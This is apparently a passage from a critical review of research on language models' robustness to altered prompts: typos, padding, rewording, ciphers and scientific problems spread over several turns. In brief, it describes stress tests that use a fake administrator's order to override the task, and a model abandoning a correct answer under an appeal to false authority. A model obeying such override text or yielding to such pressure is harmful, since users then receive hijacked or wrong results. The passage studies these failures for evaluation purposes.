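The researchers call these findings inconclusive, with good reason. Each model had only three or four results per benchmark. The researchers rescaled these so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, which made Mixtral's 4-point range on Flipkart count as much as its 23-point range on DDXPlus. With 300 reviews, a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. Llama 2 7B's results on DDXPlus after rewriting also seem to contain a misprint, since its accuracy is 60% but its recall is 16%, and the two are identical in every other result on that dataset. More importantly, the study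 tests whether the same repair helps in both cases, not whether models that resist attacks also cope better with unfamiliar text.

The 2025 workshop paper *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification* treats adversarial text as one kind of distribution shift. It measures classification accuracy when the worked examples in a prompt come from a different subject area or dialect than the text to be classified, or when that text is adversarial and the examples are not. Accuracy was significantly lower than with matching examples, and it fell further as the number of examples increased. Replacing the examples with a description of the target text closed the gap. The same remedy may therefore help with several kinds of mismatch, though a model that handles one kind well may not handle the others.

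It is reasonable to treat adversarial text as an ordinary shift once it is in a fixed dataset, because nobody is still searching for failures of the model being tested. Taori and colleagues show how quickly such a dataset can become easier as models improve. ImageNet-A contains only images that the model ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, but among more accurate models, each additional point on the original test brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Similarly, a high score on an old collection of adversarial prompts may mean only that the new model fails on different prompts, and finding those requires a new search.

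## What current models lose

Many of the models in the studies so far date from 2024 or earlier. Brittlebench, a test suite that Romanou and colleagues at Meta released in March 2026 and revised in October, covers newer models and an unusually wide range of alterations. The researchers altered six multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA) in 15 ways and tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

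### Drops by family of alteration

The 15 alterations belong to four families:

- Word-level changes are typos, missing small words, spaces around punctuation, random runs of spaces, merged words and split words.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Added context is a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Rewording, which GPT-4o did, changes the vocabulary, changes the sentence structure or follows no particular rule.

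These are the drops in percentage points for prompts without worked examples:

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Rewording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
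| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the drop for the most damaging alteration in the family, averaged over the six benchmarks. GPT-5's average word-level drop, for example, was only 5.5 points. The word-level family also has six alterations, while the others have only three, so it was more likely to include a very damaging one.

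GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably explains why it did worse on the original questions than Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model. Its drops are also strangely uniform. Every alteration except padding lowered its score by at least 3.5 points. Spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7 points, but lowered the scores of the Claude, Qwen and 70B Llama models by 0.3 at most. The original and padded prompts may have run under slightly different conditions from the rest, which would add about 4 points to all the other drops. If so, typos lowered GPT-5's score by only about 5 points. The 95% confidence interval for its rewording drop runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, so one or two benchmarks probably account for most of that drop.

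Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial models lose about as much as open ones. This holds for the worst drop in the word-level family, but typos alone lowered Claude's score by 4.3 points and the open models' scores by 7.1 to 9.3. Claude's largest drop came from random runs of spaces, which lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 1.2 to 2.5 points. The word-level column therefore compares Claude and Qwen on different alterations. With only six benchmarks, the intervals for the worst word-level drop are also wide, at 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 5.0 to 17.2 for Llama 3.1 8B.

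The abstract reports a loss of about 21%, which appears to be Llama 3.1 8B's result with quotation marks around the text. The model's accuracy fell to 21.9%, below chance, probably because the scoring program found no valid answer in many responses, as in the test with worked examples. This problem may also have affected some other padding results. In a smaller test on three benchmarks, padding lowered scores by about 17 points for Gemma 3 4B, about 18 for an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, and 8 for Phi-4-mini.

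### Changes in model rankings

Applying one alteration to one benchmark changed the ranking of the six open models 63% of the time. Romanou and colleagues compared the rankings before and after each alteration using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same. Without worked examples in the prompt, the correlation averaged 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. With worked examples, the correlation for typos rose to 0.95.

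For comparison, if two neighbouring models out of six swap places, the correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{6\times 35} = 0.94$$

where *d* is the number of places each model moves and *n* is the number of models. The 63% counts any such swap, even between two models with almost the same score. The two 70B Llama models, for example, were only 1.7 points apart on average. On a test with 448 questions, the size of GPQA's main set, the standard error of a 50% score is 2.4 points. Two models this close could easily swap places when they answer different versions of the questions, even if neither is more sensitive than the other, and a single run per prompt can't rule this out.

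The ranking is much more stable when the scores are averaged over all six benchmarks. It stays the same under 9 of the 15 alterations, including all six word-level ones. Each of the other six alterations swaps only one pair of neighbouring models. The two 70B Llama models swap under four of them, and a pair of Qwen models swaps under the other two. An altered prompt can therefore easily change which of two similar models scores higher on one benchmark, but in this test no alteration put a much weaker model ahead of a stronger one overall.

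### Code, arithmetic and pairs of alterations

Romanou and colleagues also tested two open models on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K:

| Model and benchmark | Original | Word-level | Padding | Added context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B, HumanEval | 37.2% | 0.9% | 30.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, HumanEval | 47.6% | 1.8% | 36.8% | 40.2% |
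| Qwen3 32B, GSM8K | 65.1% | 50.2% | 20.5% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GSM8K | 53.8% | 50.5% | 49.2% | 65.6% |

Word-level changes nearly eliminated correct code, mostly because the models copied the damaged names into their programs. The arithmetic results are harder to trust because the original scores are so low. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54%, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues measured 74% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, an older and much smaller model, although they used only 100 of the problems and put eight worked examples in the prompt. The low score suggests that the scoring program missed many correct answers. That would also explain how added context could raise the score by 12 points, if it led the model to write its answers in a form the program recognised.

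Two alterations together usually lowered accuracy more than one did. On MMLU, some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by about 45%, apparently meaning percentage points. The order also mattered, because the second alteration is applied to text that the first has already changed. Qwen3 8B was the only model tested on pairs, and it had lost more accuracy from padding than the other Qwen models, so other models might lose less from the same pairs.

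### How the loss grows with the damage

By default, Brittlebench gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, a far higher rate than most people's. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number rose. Extra spaces and line breaks had little effect in any quantity, while quotation marks did more harm as their number increased.

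Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, measured the effect of typos at three fixed rates. They altered 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question and tested twelve open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over the twelve models, the drops on MMLU were:

| Error | 10% of words | 30% of words | 50% of words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong letters | 1.6 points | 3.9 points | 6.1 points |
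| Missing letter | 1.3 points | 3.2 points | 5.4 points |
| Doubled letter | 0.8 points | 1.7 points | 2.7 points |

The loss grows slightly more slowly than the number of damaged words, so there is no sign of a sudden collapse in this range. A doubled letter probably does less harm because the correct spelling is still easy to recognise. The 6-point drop at the highest rate is close to the typo drops in Brittlebench, although the models and most of the benchmarks differ.

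The pattern was less clear on the other benchmarks. Scores on GPQA went up and down without a trend, which Kodavali and Singh attribute to the difficulty of the questions. A simpler explanation is that most of the models scored between 24% and 34% on the original questions. Guessing gives 25%, so they had little accuracy to lose. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, the original scores for the two versions of Gemma 2 2B are almost certainly faulty. They were 7% and 9%, below the 10% expected from guessing, and rose to 22% and 29% when 10% of the words had typos, which made these models seem the most robust. On MMLU, the same two models lost 5.0 and 4.6 points at the highest typo rate, a fairly ordinary amount.

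Changing the answer options lowered scores far more than typos did. When Kodavali and Singh replaced the correct option with "None of these", Phi-4's score on MMLU fell from 77% to 34%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 63% to 5%. This is a different and probably harder task, because the model has to reject every other option instead of recognising a correct one.

One paper compared the word frequencies in the original and altered versions of MMLU-Pro, found no significant difference, and concluded that the two followed the same distribution. This doesn't show that the altered questions are in-distribution for the models, because word frequencies within a benchmark can't show whether a misspelling such as "becquse" was as common as "because" in the training text.

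### A test with five levels of severity

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) found much smaller losses in stronger models. The study created 4,473 altered versions of the 100 GSM8K problems behind GSM-Symbolic, at five levels of severity. Most levels depended on how much of the text had changed, measured by comparing characters with the original. Automatic checks rejected versions that changed the numbers or the meaning.

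Golsefid gives more weight to heavily altered problems. If a model answers correctly when 10% of the text has changed and incorrectly when 40% has changed, its plain accuracy is 50%, but its weighted accuracy is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. These are the weighted results, with plain accuracy in the first row:

| Alteration | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
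| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typos and similar noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Longer context | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

The study also tests for a *collapse point*, the lowest level at which a model scores below 80% of its original accuracy. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had no collapse point in the first five kinds of alteration. Phi-4-mini collapsed at the second level of noise, and GPT-4o mini at the first level of irrelevant sentences and the third level of added context. The threshold is lenient, since o4-mini could fall from 98% to 79% without collapsing, but its losses in the table were under 2 points.

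Across all the tests, o4-mini's accuracy fell to 65% at the fifth level, but that figure covers more than severe typos and rewordings. The fifth level also includes problems with an impossible premise, where the right response is to point out the problem. The three commercial models did so only 7–8% of the time. Other tests at this level use the most forceful conflicting instructions, such as a fake administrator's order to override the task, which put pressure on the model rather than reword the same request.

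The meaning checks may also have made the test easier. They rejected 21% of all candidates. A noisy problem passed only if it was clear enough for another language model to confirm that it meant the same as the original, so the checks may have removed some of the noise that would have confused the tested models.

### Larger models and more reasoning

Larger models usually lose slightly less to typos. In Brittlebench, Qwen3 lost 9.3 points with 4 billion parameters, 8.5 with 8 billion and 7.5 with 32 billion. Llama 3.1 lost 9.3 points with 8 billion parameters and 7.1 with 70 billion.

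Kodavali and Singh found no clear connection between a model's size and how much typos lower its score, but this depends partly on how the loss is measured. With typos in half the words, Llama 3.2 1B lost 5.5 points on MMLU and Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, lost 6.8. But the Llama model had scored only 21 points above chance without typos, so it lost about a quarter of that margin, while Phi-4 lost about an eighth of its own. Training also matters. Phi-3.5-mini lost 10.6 points, the most of the twelve models, and Kodavali and Singh suggest this may be because its developers trained it on synthetic and filtered text that contains few errors.

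Romanou and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps by prompting Claude Opus 4.5 to work step by step. They used typos, missing small words and random spaces:

| | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without step-by-step prompting | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
| With step-by-step prompting | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |

The drop is 0.41 points smaller with reasoning, a reduction of 15% (the paper gives 17% because it divides by the smaller drop). Even 15% may overstate how much reasoning helps with damaged text in particular. Reasoning lowered the error rate from 8.0% to 7.0% on the original questions and from 10.8% to 9.4% on the altered ones, about 13% fewer errors in both cases. Claude apparently became slightly better at answering questions in general, which also made the drop smaller.

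This tested the effect of a prompt that asks for reasoning, not the effect of turning on a model's reasoning mode. Brittlebench's standard instructions also allow a model to reason before it answers. If the researchers used those instructions for the first row, Claude may have reasoned in both conditions.

They then had GPT-5 rate the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 100. The alterations lowered the ratings by about 2 points, and answers with higher-rated reasoning were more often correct. Romanou and colleagues infer that reasoning protects a model only if the alteration doesn't damage the reasoning itself. That is plausible, but GPT-5 could see the correct answer while rating. Although it was told to ignore whether the model was right, it may still have given lower ratings to reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

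### Scientific problems over several turns

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma et al., 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on longer tasks. It split 620 scientific problems into conversations of 3 to 13 turns, in which later steps depend on earlier results, and introduced one change partway through. A task counted as solved only if the final answer was correct and the solution was scientifically valid, according to both Claude Opus 5 and human annotators.

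Only the first three of the thirteen changes are shifts in how the same information is expressed. The others remove information, add false or conflicting content, or put pressure on the model. These are the average drops for the eight models:

| Type | Change | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift | Different scientific terms | 5.2 |
| Shift | Different units | 5.5 |
| Shift | Different symbols | 5.6 |
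| Missing information | A necessary condition left out | 21.5 |
| False or conflicting content | Disagreement between sources | 5.7 |
| False or conflicting content | Wrong citation | 11.2 |
| False or conflicting content | False premise | 25.6 |
| False or conflicting content | Unsuitable method suggested | 34.0 |
| False or conflicting content | Corrupted data | 44.5 |
| False or conflicting content | Contradiction of an earlier step | 51.4 |
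| False or conflicting content | Correlation treated as causation | 66.7 |
| Pressure | Uncertainty discouraged | 9.7 |
| Pressure | Appeal to an alleged authority | 53.4 |

The largest drops therefore come from models accepting bad information and giving in to pressure. These are serious problems, but they don't involve unfamiliar wording. In one published example of pressure, an agent abandons its correct result of 259 days for the travel time to Mars and reports 519 after reading a note with the claim that a panel of experts regards a full orbit as the accepted time.

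The shifts caused smaller but still noticeable losses. One task uses "nucleon number" for the mass number of a chlorine atom. The agent takes this to mean the number of neutrons and gets 37 instead of 20. Another task gives the mass of an electron in grams instead of kilograms, and the agent uses the number without converting it. Changing units adds a step to the calculation, so the change in form only partly explains that drop. Some symbol changes also reuse a letter for a different quantity, which could confuse a person too.

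Using different terms in the prompts lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 5 by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for GPT-5.6 and 6.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini solved more of the altered tasks, 89% against Claude's 81%, because its accuracy on the original prompts was 95%. Accuracy on the altered prompts is more useful than the drop for choosing a model for such tasks.

Changes late in a conversation did more harm than early ones. Different terms lowered scores by an average of 3.4 points early on and 9.6 points late, and different units lowered them by 3.7 and 10.9. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a late change leaves fewer chances to detect a mistake. When the effect of any of the thirteen changes lasted beyond the turn in which it first appeared, it was still present at the end of the conversation 83% of the time.

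### Why studies disagree about frontier models

Golsefid's results suggest that altered wording hardly affects strong models, while Romanou and colleagues conclude that strong models are about as sensitive to it as weaker ones. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences between their tests.

Reasoning effort is one likely cause. The most robust model in Golsefid's tests, o4-mini, is a reasoning model, while GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in Brittlebench. Similarly, in the earlier results, GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on encoded mathematics problems at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-5.2 lost 19.5 points on new program inputs, probably with reasoning off. But none of these comparisons uses the same model on the same task. Step-by-step prompting helped Claude only a little, which also suggests that reasoning may not help equally in every case. A direct test would give the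 same model the same damaged questions with reasoning on and off.

The benchmark and the type of damage matter too. GSM8K problems are easy for strong models, and misspelling "apples" as "aples" doesn't change a sum as long as the numbers are intact. In a question about medicine or law, the answer may depend on the damaged word. Golsefid also rejected noise that obscured the meaning, whereas Romanou and colleagues damaged about half the words and checked only a sample of the results. Lyu and colleagues didn't damage any text, but even a correct synonym could mislead the model, and in a difficult problem one misunderstanding can spoil the rest of the solution.

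Scoring can change the size of a drop considerably. In Brittlebench's main results, the three alterations from the reasoning test lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points. In the reasoning test, the drop without step-by-step prompting was only 2.8 points. That test left out answers that the scoring program couldn't read, and it apparently pooled all the questions instead of weighting each benchmark equally. Either difference could account for the smaller drop. If the unreadable answers are the reason, almost half of Claude's loss in the main results came from answers in the wrong format. That would matter to a developer whose software has to read the answers, but much less to a person reading the response.

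The results are more consistent when the alterations are similar. Fluent rewording lowered the scores of the strongest models in both studies by less than 3 points, except for GPT-5, whose uniform losses are unexplained. Typos in about half the words lowered most models' scores on multiple-choice questions by 4 to 9 points, and typos in a tenth of the words lowered the scores of the small models in LANTERN by less than 2 points on average. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the open models on typos but still lost more than 4 points, so its size and general ability did not prevent losses.

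## Why unfamiliar prompts cause errors

A drop in accuracy is not enough to identify what went wrong inside the model. In some cases the model had memorised the original item. For the others, researchers have proposed that the text is improbable, that typos break it into the wrong tokens, that the model's internal values shift, or that fine-tuning has taught the model to answer well only in a certain style. More than one cause can apply at once.

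### Improbable answers and rare tasks

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that training on next-word prediction affects everything a language model does. They predicted that accuracy would depend on how common the task is in internet text, how probable the correct output is, and, to a lesser extent, how probable the input is. They expected this even for tasks where a simple rule gives the only correct answer.

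One such task is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The argument about outputs uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output})$$

If the model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every output except the correct one, and the second factor wouldn't matter. With imperfect knowledge, several outputs remain possible. Suppose the encoded letters favour "owl" over "own" by 10 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times more probable at that point in the sentence. The model will then prefer "own" by 100 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if they came from this calculation, not that models carry it out.

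They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| What differed | More probable case | Less probable case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output, decoding a shift of 13 | News sentences: 51% | Shuffled words: 13% |
| Output, reversing a list of words | Sentences: 97% | Shuffled words: 53% |
| Task, decoding a shift cipher | Shift of 3: 76% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Task, sorting words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |
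| Task, arithmetic | × 9/5, + 32: 33% | × 7/5, + 31: 0% |
| Input, encoding with a shift of 13 | Probable sentences: 21% | Improbable sentences: 11% |

The common arithmetic task converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. On the ciphers, GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and at least 50% with shifts of 3 and 13, but under 3% with every other shift. These three shifts are also the most common in C4, a large collection of web text. Accuracy doesn't follow frequency exactly, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common.

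In the most convincing test, the researchers predicted which errors the models would make. They changed one word in ordinary sentences to an unlikely one, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", then encoded the sentences for the models to decode. Both models produced the expected word, such as "own", more often than the correct one. But probability didn't explain every error. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language", apparently taking the subject of ciphers from the instructions.

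This explanation fits encoded prompts better than typos or rewordings. A typo changes the input but not the correct output, and input probability had the weakest effect. It had no significant effect on GPT-3.5's encoding.

### Newer tests of the probability account

A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reported results from some of the same tests on OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable. That 45-point gap is larger than GPT-4's 38-point gap, although GPT-4's accuracy on the most probable outputs was lower.

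Task rarity had a much weaker effect. o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of each task until the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also wrote more reasoning on some rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. Reasoning may therefore have compensated for the difficulty without removing it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could affect either how o1 writes its reasoning or how it chooses between possible lines of reasoning, but they couldn't check because the reasoning was hidden.

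Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to measure which answers a model prefers when the prompt gives no evidence for any of them. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. No shift was more plausible than another, yet all three models had clear preferences. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one small shift, which the researchers suggest may reflect Julius Caesar's use of a shift of 3. Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts. These preferences are consistent with the Bayesian argument, but the models may just prefer some numbers to others. Asking for a number between 0 and 25 in an unrelated question would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment also didn't test whether the models decode their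 preferred shifts best.

Rare words don't always cause errors either. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) measures whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when the words are common or very rare. It does this both by comparing the probabilities of the two sentences and by asking the model a yes-or-no question:

| Construction | Probabilities: common → rare words | Yes or no: common → rare words |
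| --- | --- | --- |
| One type of passive | 80.4% → 65.8% | 91.4% → 76.2% |
| Causative verbs | 73.8% → 74.1% | 93.1% → 83.9% |
| "There" as a dummy subject | 86.0% → 88.6% | 88.5% → 76.1% |

In the last two rows, rare words lowered accuracy only when the model had to answer a question. The models had apparently learned the grammar but applied it less reliably. The passive is different because some verbs have no passive form, and a model has seen fewer examples from which to learn whether a rare verb has one.

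The theory behind rewording prompts with common words also relies on an unproven link between probable text and correct answers. Lu and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a model gives higher probability to paraphrases with more common words. They then argue, but do not prove, that such text is more likely to activate the right reasoning inside the model.

### Broken tokens and diverted attention

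Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, looked for the cause in how typos change a model's input. (This is a different team from the one behind PromptRobust.) They altered a tenth of the words in questions from four benchmarks, either by hitting a neighbouring key or by swapping two letters. For comparison, they also inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which make the prompt longer without damaging any words. These are the results on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K:

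| Model | Original | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters | Fillers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |

The proposed explanation is that the tokenizer splits a misspelled word into unusual tokens, which draw *attention* away from the rest of the prompt. At each layer, a model updates each token's internal values by mixing in information from other tokens, and attention is the set of weights in that mixture. The weights add up to 1, so more attention to the unusual tokens leaves less for the others. Zhu and colleagues call this attention diversion and measure it as the share of attention that goes to the unusual tokens.

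When a tenth of the words had swapped letters, the share of attention that went to those words was 31% in Qwen, 19% in Gemma, 12% in Mistral and 10% in Llama. Llama's share was about what one would expect from the proportion of altered words, yet its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 28 points. Llama also diverted less attention on GSM8K than on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, but lost much more accuracy. The amount of diverted attention is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses.

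The researchers also tried to separate the effect of broken tokens from that of extra length. They gave Llama 500 GSM8K problems and compared typos with padding that added the same number of tokens. Accuracy was 64.2% with neighbouring-key errors, 66.2% with padding and 68.2% with swapped letters, compared with 69.4% for the original problems. A 2-point difference on 500 problems is about one standard error, so this is weak evidence that broken tokens matter more than length. Swapped letters also lowered accuracy by 1 point here but by 28 points in the main results, which is odd because the model, benchmark and share of damaged words were the same.

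In a larger analysis of 4,160 questions that the models had originally answered correctly, broken tokens were the best predictor of new errors. But the analysis pooled prompts with different typo rates, ranging from 5% to 30% of words. More typos mean both more broken tokens and more lost information, so the correlation can't show which causes the errors.

### When a typo hits a number

Errors seem to depend more on what a typo damages than on how many tokens it breaks. In the GSM8K problems with swapped letters, 77% of the models' correct answers became wrong when the typo hit a number, compared with 33% otherwise. Once the researchers accounted for whether the typo hit a number, neither the share of damaged tokens nor the amount of diverted attention significantly predicted errors.

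In problems that contained an irrelevant sentence, typos in the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21 points, while typos in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. Typos in either place diverted attention, so diverted attention alone does little harm.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that typos do the most damage when the model can't recover the lost information from the rest of the prompt. That is probably right, but it means that some of their altered problems are faulty. Changing 48 to 84 by swapping its digits creates a different problem with a different answer. No reader could recover the original number, so marking the model's answer wrong doesn't measure its robustness to typos.

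The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B with typical mistakes from scanning software, which broke more tokens than swapped letters did but lowered accuracy less. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95% to 91% with scanning errors and to 79% with swapped letters. The researchers suggest that the model had seen the pieces left by scanning errors before. Another possibility is that swapping did more damage to the numbers, because a reader can still guess a badly scanned digit but not the original order of two swapped ones.

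### GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 with typos

The same study tested two OpenAI models on 100 questions from each benchmark. When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, it solved 90% of the original arithmetic problems, 86% of those with neighbouring-key errors and 70% of those with swapped letters. Without written steps it solved only 42% of the originals, so writing out the steps helped a great deal, but typing errors still lowered its accuracy.

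The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high, a comparison of the kind that Brittlebench lacked:

| Benchmark | Reasoning | Original | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | Off | 88% | 77% | 87% |
| BoolQ | High | 89% | 70% | 86% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | Off | 95% | 79% | 88% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | High | 91% | 83% | 90% |
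| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | Off | 83% | 77% | 86% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | High | 86% | 63% | 78% |
| GSM8K | Off | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| GSM8K | High | 96% | 87% | 73% |

On average, neighbouring-key errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 points with it on. Zhu and colleagues infer that reasoning amplifies the damage by carrying early misreadings through more steps, but the samples are too small to be confident of this. With 100 questions per benchmark, the 9-point gap on GSM8K with swapped letters is only about 1.5 standard errors, and on PIQA the model did better with reasoning when the text had typos. The results are stronger evidence that reasoning didn't protect the model than that it made the damage worse.

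GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on Golikov and colleagues' encoded competition problems, which look far stranger than text with a few typos. Those encodings were reversible, so the model could recover every digit. Its much larger loss on GSM8K with swapped letters is easier to explain by lost information than by unfamiliar text.

### Restoring the tokens and the attention

To test the causes directly, Zhu and colleagues ran the open models on the original and damaged versions of 100 GSM8K problems. They copied the attention pattern, the initial values that represent each token, or both from the original run into the damaged one. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy this recovered. A negative number means accuracy fell further.

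| Copied from the original run | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Token values only | 56% | 25% | −27% | 21% |
| Both | 71% | 54% | 45% | −50% |

Typos had lowered Llama's accuracy by 34 points, and copying the token values alone restored about 19 of them. Copying token values alone produced a significant gain only in Llama, while copying both helped significantly in three of the four models. The percentages for Qwen are less reliable because typos had lowered its accuracy by only 14 points.

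Zhu and colleagues conclude that typos damage both the tokens and the attention, and that repairing only one is not enough. In a separate test, reducing attention to unusual tokens lowered accuracy by up to 31 points, which suggests that a model needs to attend to those tokens to work out the intended word.

Another possible reason copying attention alone did harm is that an attention pattern from one run may not work with token values from another, even if neither run has typos. Swapping attention patterns between two clean wordings of a problem would show how much damage the procedure itself causes. Copying both the attention pattern and the token values nearly reconstructs the original prompt, so some recovery is unsurprising.

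### How far the internal states move

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, studied a more general explanation: two prompts with the same meaning get different answers because they produce different internal values. A model's *hidden state* is the list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer. If a change in wording moves the hidden state from *h*₀ to *h*₁, the effect on the log-probability of an answer *y* is approximately limited by

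$$\left|\log P(y\mid h_1)-\log P(y\mid h_0)\right| \lesssim \left\|\nabla_h \log P(y\mid h_0)\right\|\cdot\left\|h_1-h_0\right\|$$

The first factor on the right is how steeply the log-probability changes as the state moves, and the second is how far the state moves. If the steepness is 0.05 and the state moves by 20, the log-probability changes by at most about 1, so the answer's probability changes by at most a factor of about 2.7. The approximation is reliable only for small movements.

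Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, unlike an image classifier, which brings pictures of the same kind of object closer together.

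The comparison isn't fair because Liu and Chu rescaled the image model's values to the same length before measuring distances, but didn't rescale the language models' values. Hidden states in language models usually get longer in later layers, which increases the distance between them even if their directions stay equally similar. A high limit also doesn't mean that the answers differ much.

The study compared seven kinds of modification:

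- replacing a word with a synonym in the first half of the template
- doing the same in the second half
- slightly shifting the positions of the tokens
- substantially changing the order of the tokens
- typos
- extra or missing spaces, changed capitals and extra punctuation
- rewording by GPT-5.4, which replaced one to three words

In most cases, typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes in spacing and punctuation, and then rewording. Large changes in token order moved them more than small ones. It is unclear whether synonyms or changes in order have more effect, because the main text reports that order does, while the appendix, which covers all 11 models, reports the opposite in every case.

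Liu and Chu tested whether the movement causes the difference in answers by copying the hidden state from one prompt's run into the other's at a chosen layer. With Qwen1.5 4B on science questions, the two log-probabilities originally differed by 2.49 on average. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the model reduced this difference to 1.66, copying it halfway through reduced it to 1.06, and copying it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. The last of these reduced the typical ratio between the two probabilities from 12 to 2.

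This confirms that the difference passes through the hidden states, but that is nearly inevitable in a neural network. Copying the state at a later layer leaves fewer layers in which the two runs can diverge. The experiment doesn't explain why a typo changes the state so much.

Some of the measured sensitivity to the template may be harmless. The template accounted for more of the variation in the models' output scores than the question did, except in the two smallest GPT-2 models. But some templates end with "Answer:" and others end with the last option. It is reasonable for a model to predict a different next token after each, even if it would choose the same answer.

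### Habits learned in fine-tuning

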